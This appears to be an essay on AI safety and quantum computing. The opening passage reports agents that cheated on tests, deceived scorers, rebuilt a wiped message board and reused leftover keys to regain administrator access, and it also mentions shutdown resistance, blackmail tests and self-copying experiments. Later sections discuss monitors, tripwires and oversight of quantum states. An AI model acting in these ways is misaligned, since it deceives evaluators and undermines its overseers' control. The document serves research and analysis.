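An agent that will do almost anything to pass its current test is dangerous while the test lasts. An agent that kept the same goal across tasks would be a worse problem, because changing the task would not remove the goal, and the agent might behave well on one task to further its plans for another. The July records contain little evidence of such lasting goals. Almost all the discussion on the board came from agents whose tasks no model had solved, which suggests that they cheated because they were stuck. Agents' interest fell when their searches at Hugging Face turned up nothing useful about scoring.

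Two events are weak evidence of lasting goals. OpenAI wiped the agents' first message board on 6 July, and a new set of agents built another within two days. This shows that the model has a stable tendency to look for help when stuck, though that is not yet a goal. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys that earlier agents had left in the shared service and used them to regain administrator control. No goal passed from one model's weights to the other's, but the keys gave the later agents access they had not obtained themselves, and stored notes could pass on a goal in the same way. A search for lasting goals therefore has to include the files that agents leave behind.

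The most direct evidence would come from separating a suspected goal from the intended one, as the CoinRun experiment did by moving the coin. Researchers could give the same model many unrelated, solvable tasks, each with an opportunity to serve the suspected goal by doing slightly worse on the task. If they suspected that the model sought to keep itself running, the opportunity might be a place to store a copy of itself. A matched set of tasks would offer storage that wipes itself when the run ends. If the model used the lasting storage in 30 of 100 runs and the temporary storage in 2 of 100, although both lowered its score by the same amount, neither persistence at the task nor curiosity about new tools would explain the difference. Researchers would still need to check that the instructions did not hint at the copying and that the effect survived different wording, since a change of wording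 removed o3's resistance to shutdown.

It would also matter if an agent hid such behaviour from people when no score was at stake. In July, the agents mostly tried to deceive the scorer. If a model behaved well when it believed people were watching, but pursued the same goal across tasks when it believed they were not, its behaviour would be hard to explain as a series of separate attempts to pass tests.

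Investigators can also look for where a goal came from. The Decoder reports that METR wants inquiries into such incidents to determine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. METR examined neither question during its six days at OpenAI. The research model is now in restricted storage, and METR could not query it even in July. In Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the attack a major warning shot and said it might be the last one people get. A reader replied that the agents were perhaps just trying very hard to complete their task, and that hiding information and influencing the evaluator had become useful ways to do it. Running the model again on solvable tasks, in a properly sealed environment, would be one way to find out whether Cotra or the reader is closer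 to the truth.

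## How much quantum computers could add to AI

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on ordinary chips, as did the models in the laboratory tests of blackmail and shutdown. Quantum hardware could make later systems more capable. It might speed up their training or the calculations they run for users, or help people design chips and produce data for ordinary AI. How much it would add depends on which problems quantum computers solve faster and whether those problems limit AI.

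### What a quantum computer can compute

Given enough time and memory, an ordinary (or "classical") computer can compute anything that a quantum computer can. It can simulate one by storing every amplitude of the quantum state in a list and updating the list after each operation. The list doubles in length with each added qubit and has about 10^15 entries at 50 qubits, so the simulation soon becomes impossibly slow. But a quantum computer still can't solve problems that are beyond every classical computer even in principle, such as the halting problem.

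A few theorists dispute this and propose hypercomputers, machines that would solve problems no ordinary computer can. *Hypercomputation* argues that people wrongly take the Church-Turing thesis to rule such machines out. The thesis holds that an ordinary computer can carry out any procedure a person could follow step by step, but a hypercomputer might not work by such a procedure. *Hypercomputability of quantum adiabatic processes* defends a quantum version against the mathematicians Martin Davis and Andrew Hodges. The usual objection is that these designs need something infinite that known physics doesn't provide, such as unlimited memory or a perfectly precise measurement.

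However, quantum computers may differ from ordinary ones in speed. Computer scientists call a method efficient if the number of steps grows like a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square, rather than doubling with every added item. BQP is the set of yes-or-no problems that a quantum computer can solve efficiently with a small chance of error. NP-complete problems are the hardest of the problems whose solutions are easy to check, and an efficient method for one of them would give one for all. For example, anyone can add up the length of a proposed route through 100 towns, but nobody knows an efficient method that always determines whether a route below a given length exists.

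Most computer scientists believe that quantum computers cannot solve NP-complete problems efficiently, though nobody has proved it. One reason, given in *Theory of quantum computation*, is that solving such a problem seems to amount to searching through possibilities that have no useful pattern, and quantum computers can speed up that kind of search only modestly. *Spacetime Quasicrystals and Computational Complexity Theory in the Road Towards Quantum Gravity* (2026) treats the difficulty of these problems almost as a law of nature and holds that physicists should doubt any new theory that would let a machine solve one efficiently.

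Quantum computers have large advantages on problems with the right mathematical structure. The best-known example is factoring, which means finding the prime numbers that multiply to give a large number. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer can do this by finding how often a certain sequence repeats. To factor 15, for example, the sequence can be the remainders left when successive powers of 7 are divided by 15, which are 7, 4, 13, 1 and then 7 again. It repeats every 4 steps. Halving 4 gives the exponent 2, and 7² − 1 = 48 shares the factor 3 with 15, while 7² + 1 = 50 shares the factor 5.

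The sequence for a 2,048-bit number is far too long to write out, but a quantum computer can find its period by interference. Spiropulu and Neven (2026), in *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI*, estimate that this would take hours, compared with trillions of years on a classical supercomputer. Someone might still discover a fast classical method, but classical methods have failed for so long that *The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025) counts Shor's algorithm as strong evidence of a real advantage. Factoring is useful for codebreaking, but it isn't used in training neural networks.

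The other main case is simulating molecules and materials, which themselves obey quantum physics. According to *Quantum-classical crossover in fault-tolerant quantum dynamics simulation* (2026), an error-corrected quantum computer can simulate how a quantum system changes over time faster than a classical computer can once the system has more than a few tens of sites. However, *The vast world of quantum advantage* notes that finding a system's state of lowest energy is probably hard even for quantum computers, although they can efficiently cool a system to a state whose energy no small change would lower.

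### Grover's search

Planning, scheduling and most machine learning have no hidden period to find. The main quantum tool for such problems is the search algorithm that Lov Grover published in 1996, which works whenever a computer can recognise a right answer.

Suppose a lock has four possible codes. The quantum computer starts with an amplitude of ½ for each. It then does two things:

1. It checks the codes and reverses the sign of the right one, which now has −½. The average of the four amplitudes falls to ¼.

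2. It replaces every amplitude a with 2 × average − a. Each wrong code gets 2 × ¼ − ½ = 0, and the right one gets 2 × ¼ + ½ = 1.

A measurement now gives the right code with certainty after a single check, whereas a person trying one code at a time may need three. With more codes, each round raises the amplitude of the right one by less. The number of rounds for N codes is about

(π ÷ 4) × √N

A quantum computer needs about 804 rounds to find the code to a 20-bit lock, which has 1,048,576 possible codes. An ordinary computer needs about 524,000 tries on average. This speed-up is called quadratic because the number of steps falls to roughly its square root.

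Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues (1996) proved in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* that a quantum computer can't do much better than √N checks when all it can do is test N candidates. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains the proof in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*. When a quantum search runs on a list with no right answer, it examines some item least. If that item is then made the right answer, the outcome barely changes until the search has made many more checks, because the search examined that item so little.

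A problem with 100 yes-or-no choices has about 10^30 possible solutions. Grover's algorithm would reduce the search to about 10^15 rounds, but that number still doubles with every two further choices. To do better, an algorithm has to exploit some structure in the problem, and ordinary computers may be able to exploit it too.

### When the quantum computer becomes faster

Needing fewer steps gives a quantum computer an advantage only if each step isn't too slow. According to *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), quantum computers are unlikely ever to perform basic operations faster than ordinary ones, so any gain would have to come from reducing the number of steps.

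Suppose that a quantum step takes a thousandth of a second and a classical step a billionth. An ordinary search examines half the list on average, so the two machines take equally long when

(π ÷ 4) × √N × 0.001 = (N ÷ 2) × 0.000000001

This gives √N ≈ 1.57 million, or N ≈ 2.5 trillion. Both machines take about 20 minutes on a list of that length, and the quantum computer is faster on longer lists.

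But an ordinary search is easy to divide among many processors. With 10,000 processors, √N at the break-even point is 10,000 times larger, so the list has about 2.5 × 10^20 items and the search takes 143 days. Adding quantum computers helps less. If 10,000 of them each search their own part of the list, each part is 10,000 times shorter, but the square root of its length is 100 times smaller, so the search is only 100 times faster.

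Quantum computing would help an agent plan ahead only slightly. At the speeds given above, one classical processor can examine all the combinations of 50 yes-or-no decisions in about 13 days. In that time, a quantum computer or a thousand classical processors could examine all the combinations of about 60.

A millisecond per step is also optimistic, because most of a quantum computer's work is correcting errors. A physical qubit typically goes wrong about once in a thousand operations, so engineers combine many physical qubits into one logical qubit. This is similar to storing a bit three times and taking the majority. If each copy fails 1 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong only about 0.03 per cent of the time. Reading the qubits directly would destroy the amplitudes, so the quantum computer measures only whether neighbouring qubits agree. An ordinary computer then works out from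 the pattern of disagreements which errors probably occurred.

Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020), in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, worked out at Google what this does to speed. A basic logical operation takes about 170 microseconds, and a useful search step needs at least 100 of them, or 17 milliseconds. They allowed an ordinary processor 33 nanoseconds for the same work. Their break-even formula leaves out Grover's constant but covers larger speed-ups as well. If the classical computer needs M^d steps where the quantum computer needs M, then

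break-even time = quantum step × (P × quantum step ÷ classical step)^(1 ÷ (d − 1))

P is the number of classical processors, and d is 2 for a quadratic speed-up. The table gives results for the minimal step and for a more realistic one from simulated annealing, a common optimisation method. The annealing step takes 440 milliseconds on a quantum computer and 7 nanoseconds on a classical one. The known quantum speed-up for annealing is only quadratic, so its cubic and quartic entries show what a better algorithm could achieve.

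| Speed-up | Minimal step, 1 processor | Minimal step, 3,000 processors | Annealing, 1 processor | Annealing, 3,000 processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic (d = 2) | 2.4 hours | 10 months | 320 days | 2,600 years |
| Cubic (d = 3) | 12 seconds | 11 minutes | 1 hour | 2 days |
| Quartic (d = 4) | 1.4 seconds | 20 seconds | 3 minutes | 42 minutes |

The difference between the rows matters far more than any likely improvement in hardware. Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023), in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, reached the same conclusion from assumptions that favour quantum computers. They compared a hypothetical machine, with 10,000 logical qubits and operations 17 times as fast as Babbush's, to a single classical chip. For a quadratic speed-up to put the quantum computer ahead within two weeks, checking a candidate could take at most 68 elementary logical operations, which is too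 few to multiply two ordinary decimal numbers even once. With a quartic speed-up, the check could include 2.8 million such multiplications.

*Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (2026) reviews later studies of search and codebreaking that agree about quadratic speed-ups. Some newer estimates are more favourable because they concern algorithms whose speed-ups may be better than quadratic. *Threshold for Fault-tolerant Quantum Advantage with the Quantum Approximate Optimization Algorithm* (2025) considers logic puzzles in which every condition involves eight yes-or-no variables. It estimates that a quantum computer would overtake the best classical programs once a puzzle has 179 variables. The run would take a few hours and require about 74 million physical qubits.

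Incudini and Mazzola (2026), in *Practical advantage beyond the quadratic speedup limit with fully-quantum walks*, study how to randomly sample the states of many interacting magnets. Older quantum methods would overtake classical ones only after running for about a thousand years. In the new method, the quantum computer also proposes each change of state, which classical programs can't imitate efficiently. Incudini and Mazzola estimate that it would overtake classical methods in less than a day. This is the most promising result for general-purpose calculation, since some machine-learning methods need such samples. But they extrapolated the speed-up from systems of only 3 to 10 magnets. Aaronson warned against this kind of inference in 2005. Another quantum method had looked efficient on problems with up to 20 variables, but by then theorists had constructed problems on which it provably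 took exponential time.

### How far the hardware has come

In December 2024, Google reported that a logical qubit on its Willow chip became more reliable as engineers used more physical qubits to build it. This had been difficult on earlier chips because every added qubit is also another source of errors. The largest version used 101 physical qubits and had an error rate of about 0.14 per cent per correction cycle. Each increase in size cut the error rate by a factor of about 2.1.

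The 20-minute search above gives a rough idea of how much quantum computers still have to improve. It takes 1.2 million steps of at least 100 operations each, so errors would have to occur less than about once in 100 million operations. If each enlargement kept reducing errors by Google's factor, reaching that rate would take 16 more enlargements and about 3,000 physical qubits per logical qubit. In November 2025 the company Quantinuum announced 48 error-corrected logical qubits made from only 98 physical ones. Its physical qubits are more reliable than Google's but much slower, and about two per logical qubit give too little protection for such a long calculation.

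Researchers have run Grover's search on logical qubits. This is an engineering achievement, but the list had only eight items, far fewer than 2.5 trillion, and two of the eight were correct answers. *Demonstration of measurement-free universal fault-tolerant quantum computation* (2025) reports that slightly lower error rates would be enough to beat a classical search that is allowed one check and one guess, which succeeds 46 per cent of the time.

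*Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) predicts that the first practical uses, including a few specific simulation problems, will need between a million and a billion operations. Chemistry, codebreaking and optimisation would need a billion to a trillion. The search that competes with 10,000 classical processors would take slightly more than a trillion operations, at the far end of the plan's hoped-for range.

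### Quantum machine learning

Training a neural network consists mostly of arithmetic on large tables of numbers. In 2009 Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published a quantum algorithm that seemed ideal for this work. It solves systems of linear equations, which appear throughout machine learning, in time that grows only with the logarithm of the number of equations. The amplitudes of 20 qubits can encode a million unknowns.

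Aaronson set out the conditions in a 2015 essay, *Read the Fine Print*. The computer has to load the input into its amplitudes quickly. The table of coefficients must have a form that a quantum computer can apply efficiently, and small changes in the input must not produce enormous changes in the solution. The solution is also a set of amplitudes, so measuring the 20 qubits gives only 20 bits, and reading all million values requires repeating the calculation about a million times or more. The algorithm is therefore useful to someone who can describe the equations compactly and needs only a summary of the solution.

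Loading data is an especially serious problem for AI, which learns from enormous amounts of it. Hoefler and colleagues estimated that their hypothetical quantum computer could take in a billion bits a second, one ten-thousandth of what an ordinary chip can. At that rate, ten terabytes of text would take 22 hours to load instead of 8 seconds. They concluded that quantum computers will be practical for problems that need a lot of calculation on very little data, which is nearly the opposite of training a language model.

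Some of the expected advantages turned out not to depend on quantum physics. In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash described a quantum algorithm that recommends products to customers exponentially faster than any classical method then known. It assumed that the data were already stored in a form that let the quantum computer prepare its amplitudes quickly. Two years later Ewin Tang showed that an ordinary computer, given data stored in a similar way, could make equally good recommendations from a small random sample in which larger entries were more likely to be picked, so the exponential advantage had come from the storage. Similar classical methods later removed the claimed advantage of several other quantum learning algorithms. These classical methods work only where a few underlying patterns explain most of the data, so the linear-equations algorithm keeps its advantage in other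 cases.

Another approach avoids large tables. Researchers build a quantum circuit with adjustable settings, which they train much like the weights of a neural network. In many such circuits, the slope that guides training shrinks almost to zero as the number of qubits grows, a problem known as a barren plateau. If the slope halves with every added qubit, it is about 10^−15 at 50 qubits. Since each measurement gives a random result, it would take about 10^30 runs to tell which way to adjust the settings.

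Designers can avoid barren plateaus by restricting the circuit. But Marco Cerezo and colleagues examined the usual restrictions and found that an ordinary computer can generally imitate the restricted circuits, sometimes after a quantum computer has supplied a few initial measurements. The restriction that makes a circuit trainable also seems to make it simple enough for an ordinary computer to imitate. They found this pattern in the cases they examined but did not prove that it always holds, and they allow that a clever starting point or a highly structured problem might be an exception.

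Even without barren plateaus, training would be slow. *Quantum computing and artificial intelligence* (Acampora, Ambainis and colleagues, 2025) lists the lack of an efficient quantum counterpart to backpropagation as one of the obstacles. Backpropagation finds the slopes for all of a neural network's weights in one pass by reusing intermediate results, which a quantum computer can't save for later without disturbing the calculation.

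In 2021 Valeria Saggio and colleagues built a small reinforcement-learning agent that exchanged single particles of light with its environment. The agent could try its possible actions in superposition and amplify the rewarded ones, as in Grover's search. If the right action starts with a 1 per cent chance of being chosen, one round of amplification, which takes two interactions with the environment, raises this to nearly 9 per cent. An ordinary agent that used two interactions to guess twice would have about a 2 per cent chance of finding it. The quantum agent learned faster, but the speed-up requires an environment that can also respond in superposition. A website, a factory or a human customer gives one definite response to one definite action, so this method could help an agent train in a simulation on a quantum computer but not learn from the outside world.

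### The optimistic case

Maria Spiropulu and Hartmut Neven nevertheless expect AI to have become "Quantum AI" by around the middle of this century, when AI turns one hundred. Neven leads Google's quantum computing laboratory, and Spiropulu, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, co-founded a company that makes quantum networks. Both have a stake in the prediction, but they know the hardware better than most critics and list many of the obstacles themselves.

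Their most ambitious example is a proposed algorithm for training certain neural networks. In their comparison, classical training goes through n examples on a network with about n weights, and does so t times, which takes about t × n² operations. If the data were already in a quantum memory, each round would take only about log n. The totals are

classical training = t × n²

quantum training = n + t × log n

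With a trillion examples and 100 rounds, an ordinary computer needs 10^26 operations and a quantum computer about 10^12, nearly all of them to load the data once. No advance in ordinary chips could match that reduction. The quantum method depends on a memory that can hold a trillion items and be read in superposition, and Spiropulu and Neven acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build one that corrects its errors at a reasonable cost. Copying out the trained weights would also lose much of the benefit, because there are about a trillion to read.

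Other recent methods don't need this memory. "Quantum oracle sketching" takes in a long stream of ordinary data one item at a time, rotates a quantum state slightly for each item, and then uses the state to sort or summarise the data. Spiropulu and Neven report that it can need exponentially less memory than a classical method. This answers part of Aaronson's complaint about loading, and it may be the most important theoretical result for AI in recent years. But it saves only memory, and the computer still has to process every item at the speed of quantum hardware.

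Decoded Quantum Interferometry is a quantum algorithm that can reach good solutions to some optimisation problems in exponentially fewer steps than known classical methods. Researchers who cite it also report, in a table of quantum learning methods, that greater-than-quadratic speed-ups exist only for very specific optimisation problems. Nobody has shown that training a neural network is one of them.

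The strongest result on an actual machine came in 2025, when Neven's laboratory used Willow to calculate how a disturbance spreads through a quantum system. Spiropulu and Neven call this the first AI-relevant algorithm on which a quantum computer has outperformed classical supercomputers. By "AI-relevant" they mean that it could help scientists work out the structure of molecules from magnetic measurements. It doesn't train a model or help an agent make plans. A 2022 experiment showed that a quantum computer that receives quantum states directly can learn some of their properties from exponentially fewer examples than one that has to measure each state first. That advantage is proven, so a better classical algorithm couldn't remove it, but it requires quantum states as input, and text, images and computer code are not quantum states.

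Companies report more immediate gains. According to Hindustan Times' *AI and quantum computers will be frenemies*, the Australian telecoms firm Telstra cut the training time of some AI models by 90 per cent with a quantum chip from the company SQC. The chip converts incoming data into a form that is easier to model. But Telstra is an investor in SQC, and the figure is hard to judge without knowing how good the classical method was. An earlier project also gives reason for caution. Google and NASA opened a laboratory in 2013 to speed up machine learning with a quantum computer from D-Wave, and a year later a paper in *Nature Physics* found the machine no better at such work than an ordinary graphics chip.

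Lower energy use may turn out to be a better reason than speed to use quantum computers for AI. IBM's Jerry Chow told the newspaper that a quantum computer draws megawatts, while the largest AI data centres draw gigawatts. But these machines do different work, so the comparison would favour quantum computers only if one could train a comparable model.

Spiropulu and Neven also argue more generally that engineers discovered by trial and error that neural networks work, long before anyone could explain why, whereas most quantum learning methods can't be tried until quantum computers are much larger. The lack of a proven advantage is therefore not proof that there is none, but this argument gives no reason to expect a large one. Any quantum method will also have to compete with classical AI, which is improving quickly.

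### Better data, materials and chips

Quantum computers are more likely to help AI indirectly, by simulating matter, the use for which their advantage is best supported. Hoefler and colleagues consider chemistry and materials science the most promising application. An AI model that predicts chemical reactions must first learn from many examples, which ordinary computers can calculate only approximately when electrons interact strongly. A quantum computer could calculate them accurately, and the trained model could then make fast predictions on ordinary chips.

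Spiropulu and Neven give the example of matter inside a fusion reactor just before ignition. Experiments last billionths of a second or less, and by their estimate a single second of data would cost hundreds of trillions of dollars. A quantum simulation could provide data nobody could otherwise afford. They also hope to determine the shapes of proteins for which laboratory methods fail. Scientists took fifty years to assemble the protein structures that DeepMind's AlphaFold learned from, so a faster source would be valuable.

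Data from quantum simulations would make AI better at chemistry and physics, but not obviously at planning, persuasion or breaking into computers. General abilities could benefit later if the simulations led to better materials for chips or cheaper energy for data centres. These advances would still have to be developed in laboratories and put into production before they added any computing power. Classical AI may also make such discoveries first. Hindustan Times reports that Chad Edwards left Quantinuum because AI was advancing so fast, and co-founded CuspAI, which designs materials with ordinary AI.

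AI can also help improve quantum computers. An error-corrected quantum computer needs a decoder, a classical program that works out which errors have occurred, and the decoder has to keep up with about a million rounds of measurements a second. Google DeepMind and Neven's laboratory trained a neural network called AlphaQubit for this task, first on simulated errors and then on data from a real chip. AlphaQubit made fewer mistakes than the best human-designed methods. Google's researchers are also using AI to relate the design of a quantum chip to its performance, and AI can help tune the many settings of a new processor.

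Spiropulu and Neven describe this as a virtuous cycle, in which AI improves quantum computers and quantum computers improve AI. So far only the first half is working. Acampora and colleagues, who call quantum computing "still a promise in the making", agree that this half is more mature. The cycle could become part of recursive self-improvement if quantum computers began to speed up AI research as a whole. At present they contribute almost nothing to it, so building quantum computers sooner does little to speed up AI. That could change quickly if AI systems found better quantum algorithms. Moving from a quadratic to a quartic speed-up would do more than decades of hardware progress, and AI has improved most at tasks whose results can be checked, such as finding new algorithms.

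### Whether superintelligence would need quantum computers

According to a more sweeping argument, quantum computers could not help bring about superintelligence at all. The argument starts from the old idea that superintelligence will come from growth in computing power. Ordinary chips are approaching their physical limits, so some writers have hoped that quantum computers would continue that growth and set off an intelligence explosion. To do so, the argument goes, they would have to compute what no ordinary computer can compute, or solve the hardest search problems efficiently. Physics seems to rule out the first, called hypercomputation, and measuring n qubits yields at most n bits, however many amplitudes they have. On this argument, quantum computers can therefore do neither, and the hope is unfounded.

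Quantum computers might offer two ways around the barriers. First, they might speed up existing AI methods, but the known gains in reinforcement learning are mostly quadratic, and an agent still has to wait for its environment to respond. Second, the human mind might depend on quantum effects, as the physicist Roger Penrose believes, so that only a quantum computer could reproduce it. Critics answer that the brain is too warm and wet to sustain such effects for long. People are also bad at the tasks at which quantum computers excel, such as factoring.

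Most of these steps are sound, but the argument relies on the premise that superintelligence would require getting past one of the barriers, and there is no good reason to believe that. As far as anyone can tell, human brains don't get past them either. People can't determine for every program whether it will stop, and they don't find the shortest route through 100 towns. They use rules of thumb that usually work, and a machine with better ones would surpass them. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Aaronson's remark that to defeat humanity, robots would "merely need to be smarter than us". A comment on the essay on the forum LessWrong adds that if complexity ruled out general intelligence, people wouldn't have it.

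Penrose argues that human understanding goes beyond anything a computer can calculate. If he were right, the premise would be more plausible, since a machine would have to exceed that limit just to match people. But few experts accept his argument from mathematical logic, and AI systems keep succeeding at tasks that people once thought required understanding.

Approximate answers are often nearly as good as perfect ones. Finding the shortest tour of many places is a standard example of a hard problem, but Gwern notes that researchers have found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.05 per cent of the best possible length. A perfect tour would be almost no shorter. Go is also extremely hard to play perfectly, but programs can beat the best players without playing perfectly.

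Complexity still limits what raw speed can achieve. In a search with no useful pattern, a computer twice as fast can handle just one more yes-or-no choice. This counts against the idea that more computing power alone would produce unlimited intelligence, whether the computer is quantum or not. It doesn't show where the limit lies, or that the limit is near the human level.

The sweeping argument therefore fails as a proof. Quantum computers may well still add little to AI, simply because their operations are slow, error correction takes a lot of computing resources, and data is difficult to load. But that would not be very reassuring, because a machine that only has to outperform people doesn't need to cross either barrier and might not need a quantum computer at all.

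## Would AI on a quantum computer be harder to control?

Quantum hardware could make AI harder to control, even if it adds little to capability, because people might be less able to see what the machine is doing. *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence Alignment Research* (Sevilla and Moreno, 2019) is one of the few detailed treatments of this problem. Sevilla and Moreno call their work exploratory and conclude that quantum computing will probably matter little to research on making AI pursue what people intend, but they allow for exceptions where safety depends on monitoring.

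### A faster machine that nobody can read midway

Sevilla and Moreno reduce quantum computing to three rules of thumb. A quantum computer is a black box that solves some problems faster than an ordinary computer, at best exponentially faster. Nobody can efficiently read its state while it is running. When a process inside it acts on the outside world, at least part of its state becomes classical, meaning the qubits involved take definite values.

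The search through four lock codes shows why reading the state is a problem. Halfway through, the computer has reversed the sign of the right code's amplitude, so the four amplitudes are ½, ½, ½ and −½. An overseer who measures the qubits at that point gets each code with probability ¼, because squaring an amplitude removes its sign. The overseer therefore learns nothing about which code is the right one. The measurement also ruins the search, because if the computer continues from the measured state, it finds the right code one time in four instead of every time.

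Copying the state and measuring the copy doesn't help, because no device can copy every quantum state, a result called the no-cloning theorem. For example, a device that correctly turns 0 into 00 and 1 into 11 would fail to copy a qubit with an amplitude of 1/√2 for each of 0 and 1. Quantum operations act on each part of a superposition separately, so the device would produce a pair with an amplitude of 1/√2 for each of 00 and 11. Two true copies would have an amplitude of ½ for each of 00, 01, 10 and 11.

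An overseer can still run the same program many times, stop it at the same point and collect statistics. But the number of runs needed to fully describe the quantum state grows at least in proportion to the number of amplitudes. With 50 qubits and a thousand runs a second, a full description would take more than 30,000 years. The program is easier to inspect, since its list of operations is an ordinary file.

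### Designing goals and monitoring behaviour

Sevilla and Moreno distinguish two ways to make an AI system safe. Developers can design it to have reason to pursue good goals, or people can monitor it and step in when something looks wrong. They argue that designing an agent's goals doesn't depend on hardware, just as safety researchers don't need to know whether an agent will run on graphics chips or ordinary processors. They would not call a design safe if its safety depended on the agent being unable to get exponentially more computing power.

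This argument is convincing for goals that designers specify. The results of the off-switch game, for example, are the same whichever kind of chip does the arithmetic. The argument is less convincing for goals that come from training. Which goal the CoinRun agent learned depended on what was easier for its network to learn. Different things might be easy for a quantum circuit to learn, so the hardware could affect which unintended goal a system acquires. Sevilla and Moreno raise the related possibility that efficient quantum search might lead developers to favour designs that rely on brute search and that people understand less well.

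Unreadable states are a bigger problem for monitoring. One proposed safeguard is a tripwire, an alarm that goes off if an agent tampers with the way people score it. A tripwire that has to read the agent's internal state won't work on any part of that state held in superposition. In 2019, Sevilla and Moreno thought this mattered little because most safety research was about designing goals. Monitoring has become more important since. METR's investigation of the July attack and OpenAI's own alarms both depended on it.

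Sevilla and Moreno sketch a tripwire that would work inside the quantum computer. An extra qubit, the flag, would switch from 0 to 1 in any part of the superposition that reached a forbidden state, and the computer would freeze that part. The overseer would then estimate the flag's amplitude for 1. If the chance of seeing a 1 were one in a million, simply measuring the flag would take about a million runs on average to find a 1, while a quantum method called amplitude estimation could detect it with roughly a thousand repetitions of the calculation. The designers would still have to define the forbidden state in advance, which is also the hard part of building an ordinary tripwire.

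Sevilla and Moreno argue that the effect of outside contact on superpositions would not make a quantum AI easier to confine. Such contact destroys superpositions, which harms the calculation, but the system can still act on the world whenever it gives up part of its superposition.

### An ordinary agent with a quantum tool

All this matters most for an agent whose decision-making runs on qubits. Sevilla and Moreno leave open whether anyone will build one. An agent that runs on an ordinary computer and calls a quantum processor for particular steps is much more likely, because quantum computers load data slowly.

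A chemical company might use such an agent to look for a better catalyst. The agent sends the processor a description of a molecule and a list of quantum operations. The processor returns a string of bits, which the agent uses to work out the molecule's energy and decide what to try next. An overseer can read everything the agent sends, the returned bits, and everything the agent writes before and after. The quantum computation can affect the agent only through those bits. A run on 100 qubits returns at most 100 bits, about as many as a computer normally uses to store a twelve-letter word.

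The overseer therefore loses little more visibility than when an agent uses a web service whose code belongs to another company. The loss is even smaller compared with how much of the rest of the agent is already opaque, since engineers can read every weight in a language model and still understand its inner workings poorly.

Some work on monitoring quantum models already relies on outputs alone. *Q-SafeML* (Dunn, Aslansefat and Papadopoulos, 2025) measured the distance between a quantum classifier's set of correct predictions and its set of mistakes. The best of the four distance measures had a correlation of 0.54 with the classifier's accuracy. But the study used only four small datasets, and with so few, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong nearly half the time. The tests ran on simulators, and the paper describes the results as not statistically significant.

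The overseer may also want to check that the processor's answer is right. This is easy for factoring, where anyone can multiply the factors, but hard for the energy of a molecule that no ordinary computer can simulate. Daniel Gottesman asked in 2004 whether someone with only an ordinary computer could check any quantum computation. For years the known methods required the checker to have a small quantum computer or to query two quantum machines that could not communicate.

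Mahadev (2018), in *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations*, showed that an ordinary computer is enough. The checker first turns the question into a test that some set of qubits can pass only if the answer is yes. The two machines then exchange four messages:

1. The checker sends a scrambling function for each qubit and keeps the secret keys that undo them.
2. The quantum computer prepares its qubits, applies the functions and reports the outputs, which largely commits it to the state it has prepared.
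3. The checker chooses at random between asking for proof that the outputs are genuine and asking for the measurements that the test needs.
4. The quantum computer replies, and the checker decodes the reply with its keys.

Some of the functions give the same output for two different inputs. The checker can use its key to work out both inputs, but the quantum computer can't. The checker therefore has information about the qubits that the quantum computer lacks, which lets it catch false answers.

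The method requires the quantum computer to carry out the scrambling for every qubit on top of the original calculation. The proof covers only yes-or-no questions, such as whether an energy lies below a certain value. It also assumes that quantum computers can't efficiently solve a problem called learning with errors, which is to find secret numbers from many equations that are each slightly wrong. *Non-interactive classical verification of quantum computation* (2019) removes the back-and-forth after an initial set-up but keeps that assumption. According to *Separating Non-Interactive Classical Verification of Quantum Computation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (2026), verification matters in practice because quantum computers are expensive, so most users will send their calculations to someone else's machine and need a way to trust the result.

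### Whether quantum randomness could make a machine free

An agent that people can monitor might still surprise them if quantum physics could give it goals of its own. Hans Briegel, a physicist at the University of Innsbruck, has proposed a link between quantum randomness and freedom. In *On machine creativity and the notion of free will* (2011), he asks how anything that obeys physical law could act freely. He answers with a model of a learning agent from *Projective simulation for artificial intelligence* (2011), a paper he wrote with Gemma De las Cuevas.

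The agent in this model stores fragments of its experience, called clips. When it perceives something, this activates a related clip, which then activates another at random, though some links are more likely to be followed than others. The chain continues until it reaches a clip that triggers an action. The agent can also combine clips into episodes that never happened, so it tries out imagined futures before it acts.

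Briegel writes that "random action is not the same as free action", since a machine that follows a random program is no freer than one that follows a fixed program. In his model, randomness matters because it varies what the agent has already learned, so the agent can depart from its past. Quantum physics ensures that nothing determined these variations in advance. He concludes that people could in principle build "free robots", even if human freedom were an illusion.

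Suppose a chess program estimates its chances of winning at 62, 61 and 35 per cent for three possible moves. An engineer connects a quantum device that produces random bits, and the program uses one to choose between the two best moves. Nobody can now predict which of the two it will play, even with a complete copy of its code. But it still rejects the third move and still plays to win. The random choice lowers its estimated chance of winning by only half a percentage point on average.

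Most programs get the same effect from ordinary random-number formulas, which start from a number called a seed. An investigator who wants to replay a game needs only the seed if the program used a formula, but needs a record of the random bits if it used the quantum device. Developers who use quantum randomness should therefore log the bits.

Briegel could reply that choosing between two moves is much simpler than what he describes. If the program also had the kind of memory he proposes, it could recombine fragments of old games and discover an opening that nobody had played. That would be real creativity, and it would give the program more autonomy in how it pursues its goal. But in Briegel's model, rewards shape which memory clips the agent comes to favour, and in chess the reward is for winning. An engineer could also let a random bit determine each morning whether the program plays to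 win or to lose. The program would not have chosen its goal, even though nobody could predict it.

Briegel says he is not trying to explain conscious choice. His more modest claim, that a machine can generate new behaviour from its own experience, is sound but doesn't depend much on quantum physics. According to *A minimalist account of agency in physics* (2023), his idea of agency amounts to acting on an internal model, which ordinary computers can do.

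### Signatures and access keys

Codebreaking is a more concrete threat to control. Many safeguards depend on digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. A server might require a valid signature before it installs new monitoring software or carries out a command to stop an agent.

RSA, a widely used method, can be shown with small numbers. An operator publishes 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. To sign a stop command whose code is 2, she raises 2 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and sends the remainder:

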